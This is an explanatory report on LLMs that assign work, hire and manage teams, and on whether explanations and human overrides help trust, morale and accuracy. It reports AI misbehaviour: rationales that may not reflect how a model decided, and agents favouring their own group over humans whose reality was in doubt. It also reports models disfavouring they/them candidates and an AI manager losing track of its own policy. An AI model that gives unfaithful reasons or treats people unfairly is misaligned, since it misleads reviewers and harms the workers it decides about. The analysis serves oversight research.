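# Explaining AI Decisions About Teams and Letting People Override Them: The Evidence on Trust, Morale and Performance

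## AI decisions about teams, and what explanation and override mean

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help run teams by picking members, dividing work, rating people and recommending which option a group should take. An *LLM-run team decision* is any such choice that an LLM makes or recommends and that affects several people. A bad decision can hurt a team's results, and even a good one can leave people feeling pushed around. Researchers and regulators commonly propose that the system state its reasons and that people be allowed to change or refuse the decision. Both safeguards come in several versions, and a finding about one version may not apply to another.

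In an invented case, five people at a small museum have six weeks to mount an exhibition. There are five tasks: doing the research, writing the wall texts, keeping the budget, building the displays and handling publicity. An LLM with access to everyone's calendars, past projects and stated wishes assigns each person one task and explains why in a sentence. Priya gets the budget, "because she kept accurate accounts for last year's show and has the most free hours in March". She had asked for the wall texts, which went to Tom, and she can click a button marked "Object".

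### Four roles around one decision

Priya is the *person assigned* because she has to do what the system chose for her. She and her four colleagues are also the *group that shares the result*. If the budget fails, the exhibition fails for all of them, and if Priya gets out of doing the budget, one of the others has to do it. The *reviewer* is the head of exhibitions, who must approve the plan before it takes effect. The *user who directs the agent* is a curator, who started the software, told it what to aim for and can stop it halfway. An agent is an LLM that uses software tools to carry out a job over many steps. One person can hold several roles, as the curator does if she is also one of the five.

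A safeguard can work for people in one role without helping those in another. For example, the reasons given for a decision may help the head of exhibitions catch a mistake, but Priya may still find them insulting.

Researchers have studied the person who reviews an AI's decision much more than the person assigned or the group. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 54 experiments on human-AI teams from papers published before April 2025. By far the most common set-up was one person with one AI. The AI advised in 32 of the studies and managed in only 2, and in 18 the human's job was to accept or reject a recommendation. The review searched only for the phrase "human-AI team", so it would miss studies that don't use the phrase, which might include studies of delivery drivers under a dispatch algorithm.

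For users who direct an AI agent, it matters a lot when they can step in. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort these opportunities by time (before, during or after the task) and by kind (judging the output, giving guidance or making corrections). Most of the research agents they surveyed leave people to set the goal and check the work. The role is also spreading to people who didn't ask to be managers. Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots* describes a 30-person startup where each of 16 engineers oversees about five agents.

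### What LLMs do in teams in 2026

The fullest version of the idea is the "manager agent", which *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a research goal. The agent would break a broad goal into tasks and work out which depend on which, assign each task to a human or an AI worker, track progress, revise the plan when something changes, and keep the person who set the goal informed. That person would be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", meaning they set objectives and watch while the software makes moment-to-moment decisions without waiting for approval. This is a large change for override, because each decision stands until somebody notices it and steps in.

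Masters and colleagues tested managers built on OpenAI's GPT-5 in 20 simulated projects. A manager that reasoned step by step scored 0.31 on goal completion. One that assigned all the tasks at the start scored 0.50, but it followed the project's constraints less closely (0.48 against 0.59). Newer models have replaced GPT-5, so these scores probably understate what a manager agent can do now. The simulation also used software in place of human workers, so it provides no evidence on trust or morale. The paper does list risks to human workers: biased allocation, being blamed for the system's failures, and intrusive monitoring.

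The best-documented case outside simulations is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, gave Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000 and the task of managing the business, "including its two human employees" (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). In a related experiment at a café, the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026).

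Luna also took part in a dismissal. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the agent had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The lab formally employs all the staff so that nobody's livelihood depends on the AI's judgement alone. In this report's terms, the lab was the reviewer, but it had also raised the question of the worker's fit, and few ordinary employers would watch an AI manager this closely.

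### Rule explanation and outcome explanation

A *rationale* is the reasons a system gives for a decision, in words or figures. A *rule explanation* describes how the system decides in general, such as "experience counts most, then free hours, then personal wishes" at the museum. An *outcome explanation* describes why the system made a particular decision, and Priya's sentence about last year's accounts is meant to be one. Priya could accept the rule and dispute its application to her, or the other way round.

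Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, built both kinds of explanation for groups that used an algorithm to share out food. The rule explanation, which they call "standards clarity", used illustrations to show how the algorithm handles people's preferences and what it guarantees. The outcome explanation was a table with a column for each person and a row for each item. Each cell showed how much that person wanted that item, and highlighted cells showed who got what.

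Those explanations rested on methods that people could check. The food-sharing algorithm follows fixed steps, and mathematicians can prove things about the result. With three or more people, for instance, everyone receives at least three quarters of their "maximin share", the value a person could be sure of if they divided the goods into bundles and chose last. Other systems before LLMs typically listed features, such as years of experience or customer ratings, and their weights. Such a list can mislead, but an engineer can check it against the formula.

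An LLM has no such formula to look up. It generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text, so the sentence about Priya's accounts may or may not name what led to the choice. A *faithful rationale* is one that does. Readers can't tell from the wording, since an unfaithful rationale can read just as well. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) cites research in which changing a pronoun or the sentence structure in the input altered a model's output, and hardly any system would list that among its reasons. The paper also reviews 113 papers and identifies 17 recurring roles that designers give LLMs in human decisions. In its tests of different roles on the same kind of medical cases, the choice of role also affected what the LLM concluded.

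Free text also has advantages. Priya can ask why she did not get the wall texts and receive an answer, and she can mention that her mother is ill in March, which no feature list has a column for. The danger is that a fluent account replaces a record. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, the agent responds to a request for logs separating its own decisions from those of humans by describing how decisions are made. It says it makes dozens a day, including staff schedules, mostly without human input, and that harder matters go to "the Board". That may well be accurate, but only the logs could show it. The attendance policy shows a risk of rule explanations in particular. An employee who had read it would have known the exact rule but still had the wrong idea of how the manager behaved.

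### Input control, override and appeal

People can influence a decision before or after it is made. *Input control* comes before, as when Priya tells the system to give wishes more weight than experience, or corrects the record of her free hours. An *override* changes or refuses the decision afterwards, and that result stands. An *appeal* asks someone else to look at the decision again. Lee and colleagues group changing a decision and appealing against it together as "outcome control", but only an override gives Priya the final say, because the head of exhibitions can still reject an appeal. Priya may not know before she presses the museum's "Object" button whether it overrides the decision or starts an appeal.

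*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) uses "human oversight" to mean that a person looks for the algorithm's mistakes as part of the process, whether or not anyone has complained. Oversight means that someone checks Priya's case, but it doesn't give her a say in the decision.

Explanation and control may also depend on each other. According to procedural justice theory, people judge a decision partly by how it was made, and *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) treats some control over the decision as integral to a fair process. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) adds that an explanation may not give people a voice if they cannot contest the decision.

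In a team, it also matters who can override the AI. If Priya can swap tasks on her own, Tom loses the wall texts without having a say. If an override needs a majority, the other four may be happy to leave her with the budget. A manager can weigh everyone's interests but does none of the five jobs and may not know why one of them is a bad fit. Lee and colleagues combined individual and group control. Each person first drew up an allocation they thought fair, and then the group discussed the options and agreed on one. They suggested a vote for groups that meet online. Studies of one person using one AI cannot show who should hold the override, because the change affects no other users.

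People can also have a formal right to override an AI but find it too burdensome to use. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview study of AI in different workplace roles, found that when AI acted as a manager, workers had little to explain if they went along with it but had to justify deviating from it. One worker said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

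A *productive override* replaces a wrong AI decision with a right one, but people can also replace a right decision with a wrong one. *Overreliance* means accepting AI decisions that are wrong. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which decisions were correct as well as how often people overruled the system. That is hard to establish in Priya's case, because the museum will never see how the exhibition would have turned out if she had written the wall texts.

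### How studies measure trust, morale and performance

*Trust* is what people say they feel towards a system, so researchers measure it with questionnaires. *Reliance* is how often people follow the system's recommendations. The two don't always match. For example, a worker who would have to defend every deviation from an AI manager's recommendations may follow them consistently without trusting the system.

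*Perceived fairness* is how fair people say a decision or procedure is, which may differ from how fair it is. Lee and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with statements such as "My assignment is fair" on a seven-point scale, then to do the same for every other member and for the result for the whole group. Separate ratings can show when four people like a plan and one resents it, which a single average would obscure.

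Different safeguards also affect different parts of perceived fairness. Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people a fictional loan decision and varied whether it came with explanations, human oversight and a right to appeal. Explanations raised ratings of the information people received, and the right to appeal raised ratings of the procedure. The study found no effect of oversight on either rating. If it had measured only trust or only ratings of information, the right to appeal might have looked useless. The loan decision didn't involve a team, so the study doesn't show how the other members of a group would rate one person's appeal.

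*Morale* covers motivation, satisfaction, sense of autonomy and willingness to speak up. Researchers measure most of these with questionnaires, though they can also count how often people raise objections. *Performance* means accuracy where a task has right answers, and otherwise output, time or money.

A gain on one of these measures can hide a loss on another. At Andon Market, a shop managed by an AI called Luna, staff might have rated their manager highly in a satisfaction survey, but the business was down $62,000 after four months. "She is probably the most lenient boss I have ever had," one employee said in Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. Leniency may not have caused the loss, since the rent alone is $7,500 a month. Accounts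 also differ on how lenient Luna was. Entrepreneur reports that it responded to lateness only with reassurance, while Stan mentions months of warnings and extra training.

The trade can run the other way, with performance bought at the expense of the people who do the work. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, put a price on it. They asked 200 people to play manager and to give each of a series of projects to either a human or an AI worker, knowing how accurate each would be and how much the human would enjoy the job compared with their other work. The researchers then fitted this model to the choices:

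Pr(human gets the task) = σ(a + b × (human accuracy − AI accuracy) + c × enjoyment)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and a, b and c are weights estimated from the choices. The ratio b/c is the number of enjoyment points that make up for one point of accuracy. For human workers it was about 3.5, so a worker who was 10 points less accurate needed about 35 more points of enjoyment to make up for it.

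The researchers gave the same choices to 21 LLMs. The ratio differed significantly from the human one for 13 of them, and was higher for 8 of those. In a second experiment, which labelled each project as low, medium or high stakes, the human ratio rose from about 3 at low stakes to about 6 at high stakes. For 11 of the 21 LLMs, the ratio passed 20 at high stakes. Above 20, the fitted model predicts that the LLM will choose the more accurate worker in any conflict the experiment could pose. On this evidence, Priya's chance of getting the wall texts could depend on which LLM the museum licensed and whether the curator typed "high stakes". But nobody in the experiments had to do the work, so the figures measure what a manager will give up for a worker. It would take experiments in which people live with the result to show how workers respond to such a decision, and whether reasons or a right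 to refuse would change their response.

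## Why explanation and override might help, and when they should fail

The main reason to expect that an explanation and a say would make an unwelcome assignment easier to accept comes from research on *procedural justice*, which studies how fair people think a decision process is. The field began in the 1970s, when John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, ran experiments on ways of settling legal disputes. They found that people cared about how a decision was made as well as what it was. A separate argument for both safeguards is that people will catch the AI's mistakes, and simple arithmetic shows when that should work.

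### Why people accept decisions they dislike

Thibaut and Walker divided control over a dispute into *process control*, a say over the evidence and arguments presented to the decision-maker, and *decision control*, a say over the result. For an AI system, the equivalents are input control and override, respectively. MacCoun (2005) explains in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* that people keep both kinds of control when they bargain and give up both when they go before an autocratic judge. In an adversarial trial, the parties present their own case but leave the verdict to someone else. Thibaut and Walker described several such procedures to American students, without labels like "lawyer" or "judge", and a strong majority picked the adversarial one as the fairest. So people may be willing to give up the final say if they can still make their case. They are less willing when a contest would damage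 a continuing relationship, which is the normal situation in a team.

In *Procedure*, LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, including Thibaut and Walker (1976), asked 256 students in North Carolina and Hamburg to compare 12 ways of settling an assault claim. The students distinguished the procedures mainly by whether a third party controlled the decision. They tended to rate a procedure as fairer when the parties had more opportunity to present evidence and when the third party had less control over the result. In earlier experiments by the same group, people with weak evidence wanted less third-party control than people with strong evidence did. If the same holds at the museum, demand for an override would come mostly from people who expect the system's decisions to go against them.

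*What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (Leventhal, 1980) moved the subject from the courtroom to the sharing of resources, which is closer to the museum's problem. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) summarises the rules that Leventhal and two colleagues proposed. Under these rules, a fair decision-maker is consistent, puts self-interest aside, uses accurate information, allows corrections, represents everyone concerned and acts ethically. Letting people override a decision follows the rule about corrections. Leventhal's reason for that rule, quoted by Lee and colleagues, was that "even the most well-intentioned and competent decision-makers commit errors or oversights". Later researchers added explanation and respectful treatment to the list. Explanation also bears on the rule about accurate information, because it is hard to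 tell whether someone used accurate information if they give no reasons.

A fair procedure matters most to people who get a bad result. Brockner and Wiesenfeld repeatedly found this pattern in a review of 45 samples from laboratories and workplaces. In one experiment, people did a clerical task and then had a chance to take money that wasn't theirs. They stole the most when the experimenter had both underpaid them and used a poor method to judge their work. The review gives no average effect size because the studies measured such different things. The pattern sometimes reversed when researchers asked people to rate themselves, probably because an unfair procedure gives people an excuse for a bad result. People who think the procedure was fair may instead conclude that they lack ability.

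Much of this evidence comes from questionnaires, but some records what people did. MacCoun describes a study of civil cases in nine US states, where the parties could accept an arbitrator's award or go on to trial. Their choice was more closely related to how fair they thought the procedure was than to the size of the award (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20). Another study surveyed 996 people who had lost their jobs. How the employer had treated them at the end was the strongest predictor of whether they sued, stronger than the money they could expect to win. These are correlations, and people who have decided to sue may remember the dismissal as harsher than it was. However, follow-up interviews suggested that the treatment was more likely the cause.

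The people in those studies were dealing with other people, and whether the results carry over to an LLM depends on why having a say matters. Thibaut and Walker thought people want a say because it helps them get a better result. If so, a text box where Priya can describe her writing experience should work as well as a meeting, provided the system uses what she types. Tom Tyler and Allan Lind, who led much of the later research, argued that a hearing also shows people that their group values them, and MacCoun thinks the evidence favours their view. Priya may learn nothing about where she stands with her colleagues from an LLM's polite reply, and she might even take it as a sign that the head of exhibitions couldn't be bothered to ask her.

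Whether explanation and override help may also depend on how people see the AI. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, suggest that people who see an AI as a tool will treat a disagreement with it as a technical matter, while people who see it as something like a colleague may take it personally. They also expect that forcing people to accept a machine's judgement can turn a dispute about the work into personal hostility. They call the theory preliminary because humanlike conflicts with AI are new and there is little evidence about them.

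Giving people a say is known not to bring the usual benefits when their opinions have no influence. Staff at a Dutch healthcare institution answered a survey about whether their managers invited their opinions and took any notice of them. The link between being free to speak and speaking up was weaker among staff who felt more disregarded. Those who spoke up less also reported more conflict in their teams. The survey can't show whether speaking up less or the conflict came first, but it is easy to imagine similar resentment at the museum if Priya found out that nobody read the objections.

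MacCoun warns that because people value a fair process, an authority can manipulate them by making them feel heard while conceding nothing. A rise in perceived fairness is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard protects anyone.

### When an override makes decisions more accurate

Thibaut and Walker also separated conflicts about the truth from conflicts of interest, and thought each needed a different kind of procedure. MacCoun doubts that the distinction holds up in practice, and the museum case shows why, because it involves both. Who gets the wall texts depends partly on who wants them, but whether Priya would keep the budget accurately has a right answer, even if nobody ever learns it. For questions like that, the quality of an override depends on the judgement of the person using it.

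The simplest case is a choice between two options, one of them right. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *d* the share of its errors that people correct, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. The final decision is right if the AI was right and people left it alone, or if the AI was wrong and they switched it:

accuracy with override = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Without an override, accuracy is just *a*. So the override helps only if the errors people fix, (1 − a)d, outnumber the good decisions they spoil, af. Rearranging gives the condition

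d/f > a/(1 − a)

Suppose people correct 40% of the AI's errors and spoil 5% of its correct decisions. These figures are invented, but they describe fairly discerning people, who are eight times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one (d/f = 8). If the AI is right 70% of the time, d/f only has to exceed 2.3 for overrides to help, and they raise accuracy from 70% to 78.5%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, d/f has to exceed 9, and overrides lower accuracy from 90% to 89.5%, because out of 100 decisions people fix 4 of the 10 errors but spoil 4.5 of the 90 correct decisions.

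As the AI becomes more accurate, overrides help less even if people's judgement stays the same, because there are fewer errors to correct and more good decisions to spoil. The break-even point is an AI accuracy of d/(d + f), or about 0.89 here, where d is the share of AI errors people correct and f is the share of correct decisions they spoil. If the AI is right 98% of the time and people catch 40% of its errors, their overrides improve accuracy only if they spoil fewer than about 1 in 120 correct decisions.

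Losing half a percentage point of accuracy may be acceptable if people feel better treated, as they did when Lee and colleagues let groups adjust an algorithm's division of goods. Some mistakes also matter more than others. If fixing an error does B units of good and spoiling a correct decision does C units of harm, overrides help on balance when d/f exceeds (a/(1 − a)) × (C/B). If the good is twice the harm, the threshold for the 90% AI drops from 9 to 4.5, and the same people's overrides become useful again.

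Real team decisions are harder than a two-way choice. There are 120 ways to give five people one task each, so someone who rightly rejects the AI's plan may well replace it with another bad one. Only productive overrides count towards *d*, so a reviewer who is good at spotting bad plans can still have a low *d*. Holding *d* fixed as AI improves may also be too optimistic, because the errors that remain could be the ones people find hardest to see.

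### Five people and one decision

In a group, accuracy also depends on how many people must object to overturn a decision. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and five members judge its decision independently, each with the same 40% chance of objecting to a wrong decision and 5% chance of objecting to a correct one as before. If any one member can overturn the decision, the group misses only about 8% of errors (0.6⁵) but keeps only about 77% of correct decisions (0.95⁵), so accuracy falls from 90% to about 79%. If overturning it takes a majority, accuracy rises to about 93%.

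| Objections needed | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 23% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 66% | 2% | 0.95 |
| 3 (a majority) | 32% | 0.1% | 0.93 |
| 4 | 9% | under 0.01% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1% | under 0.01% | 0.90 |

With these numbers, the best rule is to require two objections. The museum could do this by letting an objection succeed when one colleague seconds it.

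All of this assumes independence, meaning that if one member misses an error, the others are no more likely to miss it. A shared rationale undermines that assumption, because one that makes a bad decision sound sensible will probably persuade several members at once. In the extreme case, all five members react as one person, and accuracy goes back to 0.895 whatever the voting rule. A majority rule is particularly weak against a persuasive rationale. If the rationale cut each member's chance of spotting an error from 40% to 10%, a majority would form against fewer than 1% of errors.

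Suppose the system mistakenly credits Priya with last year's accounts, which were kept by someone who has since left the museum. Priya knows this but the other four don't, so the sentence about her accurate accounts looks like good evidence to them. If changing the plan takes a majority, they will outvote her. If one objection is enough, she can stop the plan, but she could also stop it because she would rather write the wall texts. The table doesn't help here because it is based on all five being equally well informed and leaves out what they want.

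Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, note that explanations can anchor people who see them before forming their own view. Collecting everyone's verdict before showing the explanation can preserve some independence, but people then give their first verdict without information that might have helped them.

### When an explanation helps people catch errors

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people check the answer. In their clearest example, an AI reports that there is a way through a maze, and someone has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, that person must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws the path, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. Such an explanation can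 help even when the AI is less accurate than the person, because bad paths are easy to spot. However, a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no other way through.

Most explanations don't let people check the AI's answer. An AI that judges whether a review is fake might highlight the words that most influenced it, which shows people something about how it reached the answer but not whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments to see when a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five cases where the explanation allowed checking, but in only three of the other 24. Even in those three, people with the AI also did better than either alone when they saw just its answer and its confidence. The results fit this distinction closely, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable,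 and they did so for experiments whose results were already known.

People can check part of Priya's sentence by looking up who kept last year's accounts and how many free hours she has in March. That would expose the mistake about the accounts, but they can't look up whether she is the best person for the budget. The system could offer reasons that are easier to check for other parts of the plan, such as that it hasn't double-booked anyone. Checking those reasons would catch broken rules but wouldn't show whether the system had judged people poorly.

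Checkable reasons would also help the outvoted member. Fok and Weld point to research on groups in which one person can persuade the others when the right answer is easy to demonstrate, as in a maths puzzle. If Priya can show her colleagues last year's accounts with someone else's name on them, she doesn't need the power to overturn the plan alone.

Fok and Weld argue that whether an explanation is faithful hardly matters for accuracy. A path through the maze is useful even if the AI found it some other way. But their theory covers only the accuracy of individual decisions, and Priya may care about more than that. Suppose the system really passed her over for the wall texts because of her age. A rationale that cited correct facts about accounts and calendars would pass every check and still hide the reason she would most want to contest.

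People also have to find checking worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose maze experiment is one of Fok and Weld's five successes, explain overreliance this way. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may have weighed the effort of checking against the likely gain and decided not to check. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking easy enough.

Suppose that checking an assignment takes the head of exhibitions 10 minutes and catches 40% of errors, each of which would lose the team five hours. Ignoring any good decisions the head changes for the worse, a check saves an average of 36 minutes if the AI is right 70% of the time and 12 minutes if it is right 90% of the time. At 98% it saves only 2.4 minutes, less than the 10 minutes it takes, so approving everything unread makes more sense. Checking would be worthwhile again if an explanation cut it to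 two minutes, but not if the explanation took ten minutes to read, however thorough and honest it was.

### Who pays for vigilance

That calculation assumes that the reviewer cares about the team's five hours, but someone who does none of the work may not. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, have studied what it takes to motivate such a reviewer. The school's publication, Knowledge at Wharton, reports that they found a "human-AI contracting paradox" in which careful oversight costs more as the AI becomes more reliable.

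A simple version shows why. An employer can't see how hard a reviewer works, and so pays an amount *w* for every decision that turns out right. Checking costs the reviewer *k* in effort and catches a share *d* of the errors. A reviewer who never looks still collects *w* whenever the AI is right. Checking raises the chance of payment by only (1 − a)d, so it is worth the trouble only if

w ≥ k / ((1 − a)d)

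If a check takes a dollar's worth of the reviewer's effort and catches 40% of errors, the payment has to be at least $8.33 per decision when the AI is right 70% of the time, $25 at 90% and $250 at 99%. The employer pays it for almost every decision, including all those with no error to catch. Knowledge at Wharton describes some rational but uncomfortable responses for an organisation, such as dropping the oversight and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert.

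A bonus for each error caught would be much cheaper, since most decisions would earn no bonus. But it would also reward people for objecting, which could lead them to overturn more good decisions. Somebody would also have to establish which objections were right, and that may be impossible for a team assignment. Bastani and Cachon's work suggests instead using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that reviewers know where to look for errors.

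The paradox is a bigger problem for the head of exhibitions than for Priya. Priya doesn't need a bonus to read her own assignment closely, because she will live with it for six weeks. This is a good reason to let the people affected object, rather than rely on a reviewer alone. But Priya has much less reason to check Tom's assignment, and if an error would hurt all five of them equally, each may leave the checking to the others.

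### Control and blame

An organisation can avoid the effort of vigilance by having a person approve every decision without giving that person the means to judge it. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, observes that decision-makers who deploy AI often assume that human oversight is a safe harbour. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that it can instead turn the overseer into a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the overseer takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

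Suppose the head of exhibitions receives 40 plans at five o'clock and has to approve them by six, which leaves 90 seconds for each. If Priya's budget then goes wrong, a manager will be on record as having approved it. The override has barely improved accuracy, but it has changed who answers for the failure. Similarly, if Priya had a button marked "Object" and never pressed it, the museum can claim that she accepted the job.

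The reply is that this is a case against sham overrides, and that a reviewer with enough authority, time and information can have real control. The need for time and information fits the earlier arithmetic. For a reviewer in a hurry, checking takes more time than it is worth, and one who knows only what is in the AI's own summary is unlikely to fix enough errors to make up for the good decisions they spoil. Authority means that the reviewer's decision stands, and that they can disagree with the AI without a penalty, such as the burden of justification that workers described in *From Tool to Agent*.

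This seems right, but real control is expensive, which tempts employers to offer only nominal control. To tell which kind a workplace has, it helps to know how long reviewers get for each decision and what happens to them when they overturn one. A low override rate doesn't by itself show that control is nominal, because if an AI is right 98% of the time, even a perfect reviewer would overturn only one decision in fifty.

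## Tests of the models alone: biased team decisions and the reasons given for them

How much an override can achieve depends on how often the AI is wrong, and a stated reason helps someone contest a decision only if it is related to how the system decided. Researchers can study both without human participants by giving a model the same decision many times, changing one detail and comparing the results. Such audits show what kinds of error Priya or the head of exhibitions would have to catch, but not how anyone at the museum would feel about an assignment.

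### Human and AI workers with the same figures

Researchers can test whether an LLM favours people over software, or the reverse, by showing it the same performance figures with and without the labels "human" and "AI".

In an invented example, a call centre tells an LLM to give the work to whoever has the lowest efficiency score, which is time divided by accuracy. One worker takes 6 minutes per call and handles 80% of calls correctly:

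6 minutes ÷ 0.80 = 7.5 minutes per correct call

A quicker worker who takes 5 minutes but gets only 60% right scores 8.3, so the slower one should get the work.

Suppose the LLM chooses correctly 99% of the time without labels but only 60% of the time with them, because it favours humans.

An employer may well want to favour people over software. But an employer who had tested the system only on unlabelled figures would believe that it followed the efficiency rule almost perfectly. An explanation such as "the lowest score gets the work" would be accurate for unlabelled figures but badly wrong for labelled ones.

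The labels can also determine whether overrides improve accuracy. Reviewers who correct 40% of errors and spoil 5% of correct decisions, as in the earlier example, would lower the unlabelled system's accuracy from 99% to about 94% but raise the labelled system's from 60% to 73%.

Collins and colleagues always labelled the workers, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of the labels, but it included recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4. When the stakes were high, GPT-6.1 Sol and four other models showed no preference for humans, giving the project to the more accurate worker whenever accuracy and the human's enjoyment favoured different workers.

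Most of the models gave far more weight to the human's enjoyment when the researchers described a project as low stakes. On those projects, 17 of the 21 gave it more weight than the human participants did. Between low and high stakes, 20 of the 21 changed their behaviour more than people did. Changing a single word in the project description may therefore switch a model from going purely by accuracy to putting the human's enjoyment first. People also cared more about sparing a worker a disliked job than about giving them a liked one, while six of the models gave more weight to assigning liked jobs.

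### Pronouns and countries in software teams

When an LLM chooses among people, it may be influenced by a label that someone put in their own profile. In *Once Upon a Team*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,000 public profiles from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into 100 groups of ten. Each group had two people from each of the United States, Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. Three LLMs had to pick six people from each group and give each of them one of 56 software tasks. Each model did this ten times per group, making 3,000 team decisions for a total of about $30.

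The researchers then estimated how pronouns and country affected a person's odds of joining the team, controlling for factors such as profile length and the technologies mentioned. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference from the comparison group, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds.

| Compared with he/him or the US | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek Chat | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| they/them | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
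| she/her | 0.79 | 1.10* | 1.05* |
| Nigeria | 1.46 | 1.54 | 1.39 |
| Brazil | 1.02* | 1.54 | 1.43 |
| India | 1.06* | 1.52 | 1.05* |

*Not statistically significant.

Six of ten people get a place, so the average chance is 60%, or odds of 1.5. For someone with that chance, an odds ratio of 0.03 cuts the odds to 0.045 and the chance to about 4%. DeepSeek's ratio of 0.17 cuts the chance to about 20%. The other gaps are much smaller. GPT-4o mini's ratio for she/her lowers 60% to 54%, and its ratio for Nigeria raises 60% to 69%. The paper's introduction describes Nigerian candidates as disadvantaged and British ones as favoured, but its tables show the reverse.

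The paper's tables also show that, relative to coding, all three models were less likely to give organisational tasks to women than to men (ratios of 0.66, 0.19 and 0.24). The same was true of tasks that involve working out what the software must do. So women got relatively more coding and less planning. This allocation is still skewed, but it does not fit the paper's claim that the models gave women supportive work and men technical work.

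These figures compare different people, and programmers who list they/them may write profiles that differ in ways the researchers didn't measure. Each model also judged each person ten times, but the analysis treated these observations as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The gap for they/them seems too large to be explained by that. There is also some evidence from an earlier study by Nakano and colleagues, described by Parziale and colleagues, in which changing only a candidate's location could change whom ChatGPT recruited.

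Explanations and overrides are harder to use when a model chooses a team than when it divides up the team's work. Priya at least knows that she got the budget, while a programmer left off the shortlist may not know that there was a decision to object to. In this study, there were also no reasons to inspect, because the prompt told the models to return only names and tasks.

### Favouritism between groups

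An LLM can favour one group over another even when the groups are arbitrary. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted a classic psychology experiment for 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini. They told the agents that they were pupils at the same school and randomly assigned each one to Group A or Group B. The agents then took turns dividing points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table.

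In one version of the table, column 7 gave both recipients nothing. Column 5 gave the first recipient 4 points but took 5 from the second, so favouritism reduced their combined total. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents' average choice was close to column 7. When only the first belonged to the agent's own group, the average fell to 4.67. In another version, where favouring one's own group took less from the other group, it fell to 2.84.

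The favouritism disappeared when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, and the average choice went back to about column 7 in every version of the table. The favouritism returned when the researchers led the agents to doubt that these humans were real. In the version where favouritism required little sacrifice, it could then be at least as strong as between two groups of agents, with an average choice of column 2.22.

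The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The agents treated humans worse only when it was unclear to them whether they were dealing with humans. The experiment involved no real people, and the points were worth nothing. Still, the same uncertainty could arise at work, since a scheduling agent may receive only a spreadsheet in which some rows stand for people and others for software.

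### Why the bias runs in both directions

Most of the LLMs that Collins and colleagues tested gave up some accuracy for a human worker's enjoyment when the stakes were low, but other tests have found LLMs biased against humans. *Human aversion?* (2025) reports that an LLM making predictions gave less weight to advice from a human than from an algorithm, and penalised the human's errors more severely. The effect was stronger when the researchers disclosed which adviser was human and put the human second. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had LLMs choose between products and between academic papers. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models tended to prefer the options described by an LLM.

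Wang, Gu and colleagues suggest that LLMs pick up favouritism between groups from the human writing they are trained on, and that they also learn a norm of consideration for people, which applies only when the input indicates that a person is involved. This would fit the low-stakes result if the norm led the LLMs to put a worker's enjoyment ahead of accuracy. It fits the advice experiment less well, because the bias against humans grew when the input identified who was human.

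Perhaps the norm covers how to treat people but not how far to believe them. Assigning work affects someone's livelihood, while weighing a forecast depends on who is likely to be right, so an LLM could be protective of people in the first case and dismissive of them in the second. This is a guess, and the experiments also used different models, which might explain part of the contrast. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compares models' stated trust in human experts and algorithms with which of the two they choose when one is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and finds that their biases are inconsistent.

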